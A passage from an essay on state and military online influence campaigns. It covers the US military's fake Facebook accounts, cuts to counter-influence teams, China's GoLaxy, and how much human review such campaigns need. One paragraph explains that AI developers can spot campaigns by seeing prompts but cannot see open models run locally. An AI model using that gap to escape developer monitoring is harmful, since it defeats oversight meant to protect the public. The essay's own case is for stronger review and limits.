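A platform may have little interest in exposing its own government. Facebook knew about the American military's accounts in 2020 and complained privately. The military asked Facebook to leave the content up because many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism. Some accounts remained active. The public learned much more from researchers in 2022 and reporters in 2024.

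Many of the people who found such campaigns have since lost their jobs or their data. According to The New York Times, the Trump administration has dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that warned the public about foreign influence. Platforms have also cut back the teams that look for manipulation, according to a discussion Lawfare published in October 2025. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. That year, Meta also closed CrowdTangle, which the 2022 investigation had used to track the growth of suspicious Facebook pages.

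Critics of these teams argued that officials and researchers had pressed platforms to remove lawful opinions. That is a reason to separate research on fake accounts from decisions about what people may say, but it doesn't justify ending the search for foreign militaries that pose as ordinary citizens.

The European Union, by contrast, has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025 to study risks to the EU. This access may help expose a campaign aimed at France, but is less likely to help people in the Philippines or Kyrgyzstan.

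AI developers can now detect campaigns that platforms miss, because they see the prompts as well as the posts. But they can only monitor models used through their own services. GoLaxy uses DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a military does this, the developer can't see its prompts.

### Do small effects justify light checks?

If influence campaigns rarely change anyone's mind, a military could reasonably assign its limited number of lawyers and reviewers to missiles instead. The accounts exposed in 2022 drew very little response, which supports that premise. A 2023 study of about 1,500 Americans by the political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian propaganda on Twitter in 2016 and changes in attitudes or votes. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The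 New York Times that such operations are "harder than they sound".

Persuasion can also save lives. If messages convince enemy soldiers to surrender, nobody has to bomb them. Slow approval of those messages could therefore cause more deaths than an occasional false claim.

In an essay published by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson respond that AI has made the older evidence less relevant. They accept that earlier low-tech operations probably had limited impact but argue that subtle, personalised messages are more dangerous. They may be right, but the GoLaxy documents are better evidence of the company's ambitions than of its success at persuading people.

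A small average effect can still cause serious harm on some topics. Suppose a false claim leads one reader in 200 to put off a vaccination, and the delay raises that person's risk of dying by one in 500. The expected toll is half a death if 50,000 people read the claim, and 50 deaths if five million do. Fifty is more than the number killed at the Kunduz hospital. The Philippines had recorded almost 24,000 Covid deaths by June 2021, so 50 extra deaths would not have stood out, and no family could have shown that the campaign killed their relative.

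It therefore makes sense to match the level of review to a message's topic and reach. A post praising American aid needs little review. A person, preferably from outside the unit running the campaign, should approve claims about medicine, elections or ethnic groups, as well as any message that suddenly reaches far more people than planned.

Some limits reduce military benefit so little that a force would adopt them even without the threat of punishment. In the earlier information example, the force rejected human approval because it reduced military benefit by 0.5 units and was worth only 0.08. A list of banned topics, a cap on the number of accounts and an automatic end date might reduce it much less. If together they prevented as many failures as human approval and reduced military benefit by less than 0.08, the force would be better off with them. An automatic end date would also have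 helped the White House in 2021, because the vaccine posts would have stopped unless someone renewed the campaign.
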